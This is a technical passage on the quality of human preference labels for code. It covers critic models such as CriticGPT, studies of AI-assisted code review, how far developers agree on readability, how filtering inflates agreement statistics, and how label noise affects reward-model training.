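The researchers got round this by having contractors insert the faults. A contractor added a subtle bug to an answer written by ChatGPT, described the bug as if reporting it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description, and rated whether each had caught the bug and whether it contained invented faults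 or trivial complaints. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings, then used reinforcement learning against that reward model to train the critic.

Longer critiques point out more real faults but also more false ones. McAleese and colleagues let the user choose the balance. Their search generates 28 candidate critiques per answer and picks the one whose reward score plus a bonus for each quoted passage is highest, so a larger bonus selects a longer critique. They don't know which setting would produce the best preference labels, because testing this would require collecting all the labels again at each setting.

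For comparison, contractors from the pool that labels ChatGPT's training data also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task. In a third arrangement, the contractor edited CriticGPT's critique.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT without the special training. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because some of them did not know the libraries involved. On inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. This preference was weaker on errors that ChatGPT had made itself and that an earlier rater had noticed, as the table shows.

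| Author of the critique | Coverage of serious faults | Invented faults and trivial complaints | Preferred to an unaided contractor's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

The figures in the last column are for ChatGPT's own errors, and the difference between them is within the margin of error. Contractors helped mainly by deleting false comments. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments or left them unchanged, and they seldom added their own.

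ChatGPT's own errors are closer than inserted bugs to the errors raters see in practice, but a person had already found every one of them, so the set contains none of the faults that raters always miss. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe, but people designed them, and a language model may make different mistakes.

### Agreement with and without a known bug

Raters agree about critiques much more when they know what to look for. In their appendix, McAleese and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha for four questions about critiques of programs with inserted bugs. Alpha was clearly highest for whether a critique caught the bug described to the raters. It was lower for whether the critique was complete, whether it contained an invented fault and whether it contained a trivial complaint.

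McAleese and colleagues also measured how often two raters preferred the same critique in a pair. Agreement was low for poorly rated ChatGPT code without a reference bug, and significantly higher for code with an inserted bug and a description of it. Inserted bugs are also more severe on average, so the description may not fully explain the higher agreement. Still, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automatic evaluations, and the researchers suspect that the low agreement behind their training data was the reason.

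A developer who collects comparisons of programs rather than critiques could use the same method by including some pairs in which one program has a known inserted bug. These pairs would show which raters miss faults, but only the kinds of faults people think to insert.

### Re-rating "flawless" answers

One result in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* seems to show that critiques make raters four times as likely to notice a serious problem. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers that a first had called flawless.

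The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a re-rating with no such selection. Suppose unaided second raters would mark down 60 of 1,000 flawless answers, or 6%. If the critic flags 250 of the 1,000, including all 60, then re-rating only the flagged answers gives 60 / 250, or 24%, even if nobody reads a critique. The critic would have helped choose which answers to check again without improving anyone's judgement.

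The contractors also had different tasks. When shown a critique, they judged a specific claim of a fault, which can draw attention to a real fault or persuade someone that a small one is serious. A fair test would give raters the flagged answers, show the critiques to a random half of the raters, and compare the two groups. Most of the answers were also not code, so the 24% is weak evidence about programming.

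McAleese and colleagues ran a test that comes much closer to labelling a preference pair. They took hard problems from programming competitions and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Giving them critiques of both solutions did not help significantly. The researchers used an early critic and one critique per solution, and they suspect that the critic was too weak for these problems. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but used little computation on each critique. Their paper therefore shows that critics find faults in individual programs, but it does not show that they help raters choose the correct program from a pair.

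### Invented faults and shared mistakes

The main objection to critic models is that they report faults that do not exist. A false report about the better program in a pair can reverse the label, and the rater may need several minutes to establish that the report is wrong. CriticGPT produced fewer false reports than ChatGPT, and contractors removed some of the rest, but McAleese and colleagues concede that the absolute rate was still quite high.

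Critics can also lead all raters into the same mistake, which a majority vote can't correct. In the previous section's example, three independent raters were each right 84% of the time, and their majority was right 93% of the time. If a critic misleads all three on one pair in ten and has no effect on the rest, the majority's accuracy falls to 84%, no better than one unaided rater's. The share of pairs on which two raters agree still rises from 73% to 76%, so the agreement statistic improves even though the labels are worse.

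McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that consistent new biases in the labels could make training worse. They assume that catching more bugs leads to a better model, because testing this directly would be expensive. They partly address the risk by using human–critic teams, which invent fewer faults than the critic alone. A team protects against shared mistakes only if the human also checks the code for problems the critique doesn't mention, and an experiment with professional developers suggests that people often don't.

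Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, collected 72 reviews from 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers reviewed short Java and Python programs in which the researchers planted one to seven issues each, from duplicated code to logic errors. They worked alone, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that named every planted issue, which the researchers presented as automatic.

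Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it listed. They reported more issues than developers who worked alone (an average of 11.8 against 7.7), but most of the extra issues were minor. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted issues, even though GPT-4's review had given the assisted group an average of 42% of them. The assisted developers' comments were also more concentrated, covering 371 different lines across all 24 reviews, compared with 484 for the unaided developers. GPT-4 had missed some serious errors, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

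The experiment was small. It estimated that the review had almost exactly zero effect on finding a planted issue, but the margin of error includes a doubling or a halving of the odds. The model it used is now several generations old, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of agents that review code, still cites these findings as a caution against trusting automatic reviews too much.

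Tufano and colleagues' result is compatible with the benefit that McAleese and colleagues found, because people in both experiments kept much of what the model gave them and added little. CriticGPT was better than the contractors at finding faults, so starting from its critique helped them. GPT-4's review contained fewer of the planted issues than an unaided developer typically found, so developers had little to gain from it. Developers who received the complete review usually reported every planted issue. A strong critic can therefore raise the quality of labels considerably, but adding raters does little to catch the faults it misses.

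Even the complete review saved no time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A critic is therefore unlikely to lower the cost of a label.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. For preference pairs, a developer could record each rater's first choice, then show the critiques and let the rater change it. The first choices would still be independent enough to measure agreement, and the changes would show how much the critic influences raters. To learn whether the critic improves their choices, the developer needs pairs with a known answer. Labeling 200 such pairs with three raters in each of two groups would cost about $14,000 at the time and pay used in the previous section (6.8 minutes per correctness pair and $100 an hour).

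### Reviews of real projects

McAleese and colleagues tested critics mostly on short, single-file pieces of code and did not study bugs spread over many lines. Companies have since applied automatic review to whole projects, but most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers whether developers like or use the comments, and less of it covers whether they find more faults.

The largest deployment among these examples is on OpenAI's own code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, said that a model reviews every internal pull request at the company and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Reviews were significantly better when the model could see the whole project rather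 than only the changed lines, which suggests that a critic for agents' work needs the same access to the project as the rater. Trębacz also named developers' over-reliance on the reviews as a new risk, and positive reactions don't show whether a developer checked a comment or simply trusted it.

Developers were more selective in the 300 open-source projects studied in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations. They adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions by people. The agents' adopted suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than people's did. A low adoption rate doesn't prove that the other suggestions were wrong, since a developer may ignore a correct but trivial complaint. But in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025),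 experts who examined model-written reviews of ten pieces of the telecoms company's code found that some comments gave the wrong variable types, and that others were irrelevant or completely incorrect.

How the critique reaches the rater may also matter. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried one tool that presented a review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. However, Tufano and colleagues saw reviewers who were given a review at the start concentrate on the lines the model had picked out, so raters' preference alone is not enough reason to collect labels this way.

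## How far developers agree on readability and style

The previous section showed that raters agree more about code when they have a described bug to look for. No such description exists for readability or style, so the evidence on these labels comes from comparing raters with each other or with themselves. Much of it comes from software engineering research, where people usually rate one program at a time instead of choosing between two.

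### 390 programmers and a yes-or-no question

Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, asked 390 Java programmers whether pieces of code were readable. The 120 pieces were ChatGPT's solutions to puzzles from a programming game, each at most 50 lines long. Each programmer judged seven on average, so each piece received about 23 judgments. Nearly half the programmers described their Java as advanced, and 142 had more than ten years' experience.

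The researchers tried to give raters a common idea of readability. They first interviewed 15 other developers, showing them three pieces of code at a time and asking how one differed from the other two. They used the answers to list 12 aspects of readability, including naming, nesting, length and whether the code's goal is clear. Raters in the survey scored each piece of code on all 12 aspects and also said whether it was readable.

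Krippendorff's alpha for the yes-or-no verdicts was only 0.14, meaning that raters disagreed 14% less often than expected by chance. If 70% of all verdicts were "readable", two raters would agree on 58% of the pieces by chance and on 64% with an alpha of 0.14. Alpha was 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones. Experience may help a little, but only 36 raters called themselves beginners, and even the advanced group agreed poorly.

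### Ten colleagues at one company

A smaller study by the same group seems to show the opposite. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues had ten Java developers at the software company JetBrains each rate the same 30 of the earlier pieces. The developers scored readability and the 12 aspects on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation for readability was 0.78, which the researchers count as good agreement. Agreement was about as high for structure (0.81), nesting (0.80), clarity of goal (0.79) and length (0.78), and lower for naming (0.67) and use of familiar patterns (0.53).

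Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that the ten raters agreed because they had worked on the same codebase and shared its conventions. They also suspect that alpha was low in the larger survey because most raters had judged only a few pieces of code. The second explanation is less convincing, because Krippendorff designed alpha to handle missing ratings.

There is also a simpler possibility. The paper doesn't state whether the 0.78 describes a single rater or the average of all ten. The two are related by

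reliability of an average of n raters = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation for a single rater. If 0.78 describes the average of all ten developers, ρ is only 0.26. The scales differed too. A yes-or-no question forces two raters with nearly the same opinion onto opposite sides if one finds the code just readable enough and the other doesn't, so some of the remaining gap between 0.14 and 0.26 may come from the question.

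### One rater against the average

Two older datasets support the lower figure. Buse and Weimer (2008) asked 120 people, mostly computer science students, to rate 100 short pieces of Java from 1 to 5. Dorn (2012) collected ratings on the same scale from more than 5,000 people for 360 pieces in several languages. According to Sergeyuk and colleagues, raters' scores in these studies correlated with the mean score at around 0.5.

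A correlation of 0.5 between one rater and the mean of many ratings overstates how well two individual raters agree. Averaging cancels most of the individual errors in the mean, while a comparison of two raters includes the errors of both. If all raters are about equally reliable, the correlation between two of them is roughly 0.5 squared, or 0.25.

| Raters | Question | Reported result | Implied agreement between two raters |
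|---|---|---|---|
| 390 Java programmers | Is this code readable? | Alpha of 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ten colleagues at JetBrains | Readability on a five-point scale | Intraclass correlation of 0.78 | 0.26 if this describes their average, 0.78 if a single rater |
| Students and others in the older studies | Readability from 1 to 5 | Correlation of about 0.5 with the mean | About 0.25 |

These statistics are not strictly interchangeable. For example, alpha falls when some raters are stricter than others, but a correlation does not. Still, the evidence fits a single-rater agreement of about 0.15 to 0.25 much better than one of 0.78.

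At that level, the average of three raters has a reliability of only 0.35 to 0.5. Reaching 0.8 would take 12 raters if ρ is 0.25 and about 25 if it is 0.14, but preference datasets typically use three to five. Comparisons may need fewer raters than single ratings, because a rater who is strict with everything is equally strict with both programs in a pair.

With enough raters, the average rating becomes predictable even though individuals disagree. Buse and Weimer built a formula from features such as line length. Its scores correlated with the mean rating at 0.63, more strongly than the typical rater's scores did. A reward model trained on many people's labels could likewise predict average preferences well and still suit few programmers.

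However, the average taste of one group may not carry over to other code. Sergeyuk and colleagues applied four later readability models to the ChatGPT solutions and compared the results with the majority verdicts of their programmers. The correlation was 0.33 for one model and close to zero for the other three. The comparison is harsh because the majority found only 16 pieces unreadable, so a few errors on those sharply lower the correlation.

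### Whether developers agree with themselves

Low agreement between people would be easier to interpret if each person's own ratings were stable. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in Buse and Weimer's data and in a second dataset of 200 Java methods rated by nine computer science students. From each dataset they drew 384 pairs of programs, each pair with one rater's ratings of both programs.

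Two of the researchers independently decided whether anything in the code could explain the rater's verdicts, even if they disagreed with the reason. If a rater had marked down the program with more descriptive names, for example, they counted that as consistent because the programs did differ in their names. A third researcher settled their disagreements. The researchers judged 32% of the pairs from Buse and Weimer's data to be contradictory, and 23% of those from the other dataset.

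These percentages are the researchers' estimates, since nobody asked the raters to judge the same program twice. A rater may have noticed something the researchers missed. The researchers also grouped the five grades into unreadable (1 and 2), neutral (3) and readable (4 and 5), so a contradiction could come from a one-point difference, which few people could explain exactly. In the paper's example, a rater called one fragment neutral and a similar one readable.

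Vitale and colleagues also tried to predict each rater's verdicts individually. They gave GPT-4o three examples of a rater's verdicts and asked it to judge further programs as that person would. It did no better than an older model that had learned only from other people's ratings. Erratic verdicts would explain this result, but three examples may also be too few to reveal a person's taste.

A model that makes the same prediction for every rater also has limited accuracy. At best, by always giving the most common verdict on each program, it would match 64% of individual verdicts in the nine students' data and 47% in Buse and Weimer's. Some of the remainder is error, which no model could predict, and some may be stable taste, which a model that knew the rater could learn. The study cannot separate the two.

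### Comments, modules and speed in Python

Mokhova and colleagues asked raters to compare two programs, which is closer to how AI developers collect preferences. Their dataset has 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The two programs in each pair differ mainly in comments, modularity (how far the code is divided into functions), computational complexity (how fast running time or memory use grows with the input) or readability.

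The raters were 73 experts with a background in software engineering and a degree in computer science. Three of them judged each pair on a six-point scale, from 0 for a strong preference for program A to 5 for a strong preference for program B, with no neutral option. They saw a short description of the difference, such as "minimal commenting" versus "extensive commenting", so they did not have to find it themselves.

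The researchers measured disagreement on each pair by averaging the absolute differences between every two of the three experts' grades. One pair shows a Fibonacci function with few comments and the same function with many. The experts graded this pair 5, 1 and 1, so the differences are 4, 4 and 0, and the disagreement is 2.67. The average disagreement over all pairs was 1.74.

For comparison, if two raters chose among the six grades at random, their grades would differ by about 1.94 points on average. Of the 36 equally likely combinations, 6 are identical, 10 differ by one point, 8 by two, 6 by three, 4 by four and 2 by five, which gives an average of 70/36.

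| Difference between the programs | Mean disagreement | Share of the random benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1.93 | 99% |
| Modularity | 1.81 | 93% |
| Computational complexity | 1.67 | 86% |
| Readability | 1.49 | 77% |
| All pairs | 1.74 | 89% |

On comments, two experts differed by about as much as two people grading at random. This comparison is rough because it assumes that raters use all six grades equally often, and real raters don't. Random raters would differ by 1.25 on average if they used only the four middle grades, and by 2.5 if they used only the two extremes. Without knowing how often raters chose each grade for readability, one can't tell whether 1.49 is better than chance.

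The measure also mixes the strength of a preference with its direction. Grades of 0, 2 and 2 give a disagreement of 1.33, even though all three raters prefer program A. Grades of 2, 3 and 3 give only 0.67, although one rater prefers A and two prefer B. In a dataset that records only the winner, only the second case would count as disagreement.

A chance-corrected statistic such as alpha would solve the problem of unequal grades, but Mokhova and colleagues deliberately left such statistics out. They regard the preferences they study as subjective, and they argue that it would be paradoxical to aim for a single correct answer for each pair. This is a good reason not to treat the majority's choice as the truth, but a weaker reason to leave out alpha, which compares raters with each other without assuming that any of them is right.

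### What filtering does to agreement

The weighted kappa of 0.897 for the code pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference is surprisingly high compared with these results, particularly since NVIDIA told those raters to consider comments and coding style. But Wang and colleagues calculated it after the filtering described in the first section, which kept only the three closest grades for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart. For example, if five raters gave grades of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the filtering kept 1, 2 and 2 and removed the grades of both raters who preferred the first program.

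Two earlier NVIDIA datasets show how much such steps can raise kappa. Both consist of general requests, and the company had removed requests containing code because the raters lacked programming expertise. For the older one, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had raters score each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 in two stages:

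- It reached 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, kept the three closest of up to five ratings, and removed raters whom it did not trust or who often disagreed with others.
- It reached 0.791 after the team dropped requests on which the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer lay more than two points apart.

About half of all the ratings were left out of the final dataset. Clearer guidelines may have brought raters' opinions closer together, but the other steps removed disagreement without changing those opinions. For example, the last stage selected requests by their helpfulness scores, and kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which is closely tied to helpfulness. It rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may disagree because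 their preferences differ, not because they misunderstood the task.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used the same six grades as HelpSteer3-Preference and reported kappa before and after filtering. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw grades and rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest grades per task and dropped the 10% of tasks with a wide spread. Removing the 22% of samples whose labels rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The raters and their grades were the same throughout, so the whole increase came from selecting which grades and samples to keep.

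Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outlying grades effectively improves agreement. It does improve the statistic, but it would do so even if the raters had not looked at the answers. The scale has three grades on each side and no zero, so at least three of any five grades must fall on the same side, and grades on the same side are never more than two points apart. The rule therefore can't reject any pair graded by five raters.

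If five raters choose among the six grades at random, the average squared distance between the three closest grades is about 1.0. Two grades taken from different pairs have an average squared distance of about 9.3. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the first number to the second, or about 0.89. The table gives the same calculation for smaller groups, with the real raters' results for comparison.

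| Raters per pair | Kappa before filtering | Share of pairs kept | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, grading at random | 0 | 28% | 0.83 |
| Four, grading at random | 0 | 67% | 0.86 |
| Five, grading at random | 0 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Three to five real raters, HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 90% | 0.843 |

A kappa above 0.8 after this filter is not evidence of agreement, so the 0.897 for code is almost no guide to how far programmers share preferences. The raw kappa of 0.489 is a better guide and shows that the people who labelled these datasets were not grading at random, but it comes from raters without programming expertise who judged general text.

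How raters use the scale also affects kappa. In the code part of HelpSteer3-Preference, most labels lie near −2 or +2, while in the multilingual part, where kappa was 0.857, they cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendor for the code pairs trained its raters, openly or not, to express stronger judgements. Kappa compares disagreement between raters with the overall spread of the labels, so stronger grades can raise it even if raters still differ by the same amount on each pair.

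### Why developers disagree

Raters may disagree because they are careless, because the request leaves out something they need to know, because they apply different standards, or because they like different code. These causes need different remedies. A developer can screen out careless raters or add more raters to average out their mistakes, but neither step supplies information missing from the request, such as how large the input will be.

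The best evidence for carelessness is the 23% to 32% of verdicts that Vitale and colleagues found to be contradictory, although that share may be too high for the reasons given above. Both datasets came mainly from students, and Buse and Weimer's raters were volunteers who each graded 100 fragments. Paid experts can be careless too. Before Mokhova and colleagues collected written reasons, they looked for raters who had clicked mechanically, for example by alternating between left and right or repeating a sequence of grades. Raters in that study spent about 40 seconds on a pair, which is enough time to notice comments but short for working out how two algorithms behave on large inputs.

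Missing context explains some of the disagreement about speed. In one of Mokhova and colleagues' pairs, both programs compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One uses repeated subtraction, which is short but can be very slow for large numbers, and the other uses a longer, faster method. Two of the three experts preferred the slow program (the grades were 1, 3 and 1). The other expert explained that the slow program would call itself too many times on a large input. Whether that matters depends on the program's inputs, and the request had no information about them. In a separate survey of 25 developers, respondents agreed that their choices about all four qualities depend on the requirements of the project or company.

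This is probably the easiest cause to remove, since adding a sentence about the expected input or the project's conventions takes little effort. The ten JetBrains colleagues already shared context of this kind, which may partly explain their high agreement. The study doesn't test this, because it had no comparison group from different companies rating the same pieces in the same way.

Raters can also disagree because they judge by different standards, even when they have all the context they need. For another pair in Mokhova and colleagues' data, three experts compared two programs for finding the longest common subsequence of two strings. The pair illustrated a difference in computational complexity, and one program was so slow that it would be useless on long strings. One expert's grade slightly favoured the slow program, but the written reason was mostly about code comments and praised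 those in the fast one. The grade and the reason are hard to reconcile, but this expert was clearly not judging by speed alone. Another slightly preferred the fast program because it stores intermediate results, and the third strongly preferred it.

Developers judge readability by an especially wide range of standards. One fragment in Buse and Weimer's data is very short but has obscure variable names and no indentation. Some raters gave it a 5 and others a 1. Vitale and colleagues suggest that the raters who gave it a 5 rewarded its brevity, while those who gave it a 1 penalised its layout and names.

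Researchers also use the word "readability" in different ways. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, reviewed 54 experiments on how people read code. In 45 of them, participants did tasks with right or wrong answers, such as predicting a program's output or recalling part of its text. Thirty asked for opinions, and nine relied on opinions alone. A program's output can be easy to trace even if its purpose is hard to summarise, so two raters may give different honest answers about readability because they have different tasks in mind.

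Listing the criteria doesn't seem to be enough to fix this. The 390 Java programmers scored 12 aspects of every piece, and alpha for readability was still 0.14. They may have agreed that a piece was short but had badly chosen names, and disagreed about which mattered more. Some criteria can also be unclear. When the ten JetBrains developers rated whether blocks of colour on the screen were balanced, their intraclass correlation was −0.03. Sergeyuk and colleagues suspected from informal feedback that the raters had not understood the question.

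Developers most likely disagree about comments because their tastes differ. The experts in Mokhova and colleagues' study had passed a test on recognising which program had more comments, and this information was also shown on screen for each pair. They were therefore very unlikely to miss the difference, yet their preferences disagreed about as much as random grades would.

Even this result doesn't prove that each expert had a stable taste. Suppose half of all raters always give the heavily commented program a 5 and the other half always give it a 0. Two raters chosen at random will then differ by 2.5 points on average. The average difference would be the same if every rater tossed a coin to choose between 5 and 0 for each pair. Telling these cases apart requires checking whether the raters who want more comments on one program also want them on the next. Most experts in the study graded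 about 90 or 176 pairs, so its data may allow this check.

Asking raters to judge some pairs twice, a few weeks apart, would be more direct. If raters repeat their own choice on 80% of pairs, two people with the same taste and the same rate of random slips should agree with each other on about 80%. If the actual raters agree with each other on only 65%, the missing 15 points come from lasting differences between them, which could be in taste or standards. If they agree on nearly 80%, most of the disagreement is random error, and extra raters will remove much of it.

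Adding raters shows more precisely how many people hold each view, but it can't remove a difference of taste, and the majority may change with the group a developer hires. Sergeyuk and colleagues therefore caution that it may only be possible to match a model to programmers' idea of readability within one company, or within a group that already holds similar views on how to write code.

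## What label errors do to the trained model

The previous section showed that extra raters can average out random slips but can't remove differences of taste. Random slips make a reward model's learned scores less precise, while shared mistakes and conflicting tastes can change which answer it scores higher.

### How random flips weaken a label

Suppose that a careful rater would prefer program A to program B with probability p. Raters sometimes misread code or press the wrong key, so the recorded label is the reverse of the careful choice with probability e. A label favours A if the careful choice was A and did not flip, or if it was B and did:

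P(label favours A) = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 1/2)

Flipped labels multiply the preference probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2e. In the table, one label in four is wrong (e = 0.25). The last column gives the score difference that a Bradley–Terry model would learn if the developer ignored the flips.

| True score difference | Careful rater prefers A | Label favours A | Score difference learned |
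|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 0.98 |

The better program still gets the higher score. But at most 75% of labels favour it, however much better it is, so the learned difference in scores never exceeds ln 3, or about 1.1.

Flips also reduce how much each label teaches. Statisticians measure this with the Fisher information, which for a yes-or-no label is

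(slope of the probability)² / (probability × (1 − probability))

where the slope is the change in the probability per unit of score difference. Without flips the slope is p(1 − p), which is 1/4 for a near-tie, a pair whose two answers have almost the same score. Flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2e. The denominator stays at 1/4, because the label of a near-tie is a coin toss with or without them. The label therefore keeps a share of (1 − 2e)² of its information, which is 64% if one label in ten is wrong, 25% if one in four is wrong and 4% if two in five are.

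Label errors remove more information from clear pairs than from close ones. If a careful rater would prefer A 95% of the time and a quarter of labels are flipped, each label keeps only 6% of its information. This is because a vote for B would be strong evidence about the pair if labels were accurate, but with this many flips most votes for B are errors.

### More pairs or more raters per pair

A rater who is right 75% of the time falls between the individual accuracies that the 2024 timing study implied for correctness (84%) and efficiency (70%). Suppose a developer can afford 300 judgements from such raters. One judgement on each of 300 near-ties is worth 300 × 0.25 = 75 clean labels. If three raters judge each of 100 pairs instead, their majority is right with probability

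0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844

Majority voting lowers the error rate to 0.156, so each majority label is worth (1 − 0.312)² = 0.47 of a clean label, and the 100 pairs are worth about 47 clean ones.

A majority label doesn't show whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. Votes are unanimous on 44% of pairs, and those labels are wrong 3.6% of the time. Labels from split votes are wrong 25% of the time, which is no better than a single rater's label. A developer who records the split and uses it in training gets slightly more information from the same votes.

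| Use of 300 judgements | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|
| One rater on each of 300 pairs | 75 |
| Three raters on each of 100 pairs, recording the split | 52 |
| Three raters on each of 100 pairs, majority only | 47 |
| Three raters on each of 100 pairs, unanimous pairs only | 38 |

For near-ties, labeling new pairs once each is better than taking the majority of three labels per pair, however accurate the raters are. If raters are right 84% of the time, 300 single labels are equivalent to 139 error-free ones, while 100 majority labels are equivalent to 74. At 60% accuracy, the single labels are equivalent to 12 error-free ones and the majority labels to 9. Very clear pairs can be an exception if the raters are good. For example, majority labels are slightly better when careful raters would agree 99% of the time and the actual raters are right 90% of the time. But the model learns little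 from such pairs either way.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reach a similar conclusion for image classification. They prove that one label on each of many examples is better than several labels on fewer examples if rater quality exceeds a threshold, and their experiments with simulated and real crowd workers support this. The calculation above has no threshold, probably because it leaves out how well a large model learns from very noisy training data.

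The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, that new pairs are plentiful, and that every judgement costs the same. Equal cost is realistic for code, because a second rater has to read both programs from scratch. But preparing a pair also costs money. Three raters per pair become the better choice if preparation costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a judgement, or about $16 at the pay and speed used earlier. A pair that needs its own running environment easily costs that much to prepare.

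New pairs can also run out. *ActiveLab* (2023) describes a method for choosing, in each round, whether to label a new example or get another label for an old one. In a test on robot-navigation data, it beat labelling only new examples, by a larger margin when the simulated raters were noisier. The pool held only 1,500 unlabelled examples, and the method rechecked only selected labels.

Repeated labels are also worthwhile for test sets. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of test pairs and the labels are right on 75%, with independent errors. The two disagree on 30% of pairs, and the label is wrong in three-quarters of those cases, so a developer who studies the model's apparent mistakes would mostly be looking at rater errors. Even if each label were the majority vote of three raters, the label would be wrong in more than 60% of disagreements.

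### Keeping every vote

A developer who has several votes per pair can train on all of them instead of on the majority's choice. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares the two approaches for logistic regression. This analysis is relevant here because fitting a linear reward model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey for statisticians.

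If the model describes the raters correctly, the variance of the learned decision rule falls in proportion to 1/m when m raters label each item and training uses every vote. With majority labels, it falls only in proportion to 1/√m. Ignoring constants, 16 raters would reduce the variance to a sixteenth if training uses every vote, and to a quarter if it uses majority labels.

Majority labels also make a model overconfident. If three raters each prefer A with 73% probability, their majority prefers it 82% of the time, and the model learns a score difference of 1.5 instead of 1.

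But the advantage of using every vote depends on correctly modeling how raters vote. Cheng and colleagues show that when raters follow different response curves, for example because some are much more careful than others, adding raters stops improving the estimate based on every vote, while the estimate based on majority votes keeps improving slowly. If the dataset records individual votes, developers can try both.

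### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Repeated labels also help a developer find unreliable raters when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The method alternates between estimating the right answers using the raters' estimated reliability and re-estimating that reliability using those answers.

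Suppose three raters judge the same ten pairs. In the table, A stands for whichever program the majority chose.

| Number of pairs | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | A | A |
| 3 | A | A | B |
| 1 | A | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | A |

A simple version of the method gives each rater a single accuracy and assumes that, before any votes, either program is equally likely to be better.

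1. Treat the majority as correct. Raters 1 and 2 agree with it on nine pairs and Rater 3 on seven, so their first estimated accuracies are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7.
2. Use these accuracies to reconsider each pair. For the votes A, A, B, the probability of seeing them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007 if B is better. So A is better with probability 0.243 / 0.250, or 97%. For the votes A, B, A, the same calculation gives only 70%.
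3. Re-estimate the accuracies, counting each answer by its probability. Rater 3 earns 0.995 of a point on each unanimous pair, 0.03 on each of the three lone dissents and 0.7 on each of the last two pairs. That makes about 6.5 points out of ten, or 65%.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing. They settle at 89% for Raters 1 and 2 and 63% for Rater 3.

All five disputed pairs split two to one. The method gives the majority label a 97% probability of being correct on the three pairs where Rater 3 dissented, but only 63% on the other two, because the two good raters disagreed there and their votes cancel out, leaving only Rater 3's.

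The full method estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, which records how often the rater gives each label for each true answer, so it can detect a rater who favours the program on the left. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that also estimates how easy each item is. In GLAD, the probability that a label is correct is the logistic function of the product of the rater's ability and the item's easiness.

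These methods improve little on a majority vote when each item has the usual three to five labels, as Khetan and colleagues acknowledge. When each item has only one label, the standard method treats every rater as perfect, because no two raters label the same item. Khetan and colleagues instead compare each rater's labels with the predictions of a model trained on everyone's labels. Someone who answers at random will agree with the model less often than a careful rater will, if both have labelled enough items.

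Dawid and Skene also assume that raters err independently given the true answer. If Raters 1 and 2 both favoured longer programs and Rater 3 tested the code, the votes could be the same as those in the table, and the method would rate Rater 3, the only careful rater, as the least accurate.

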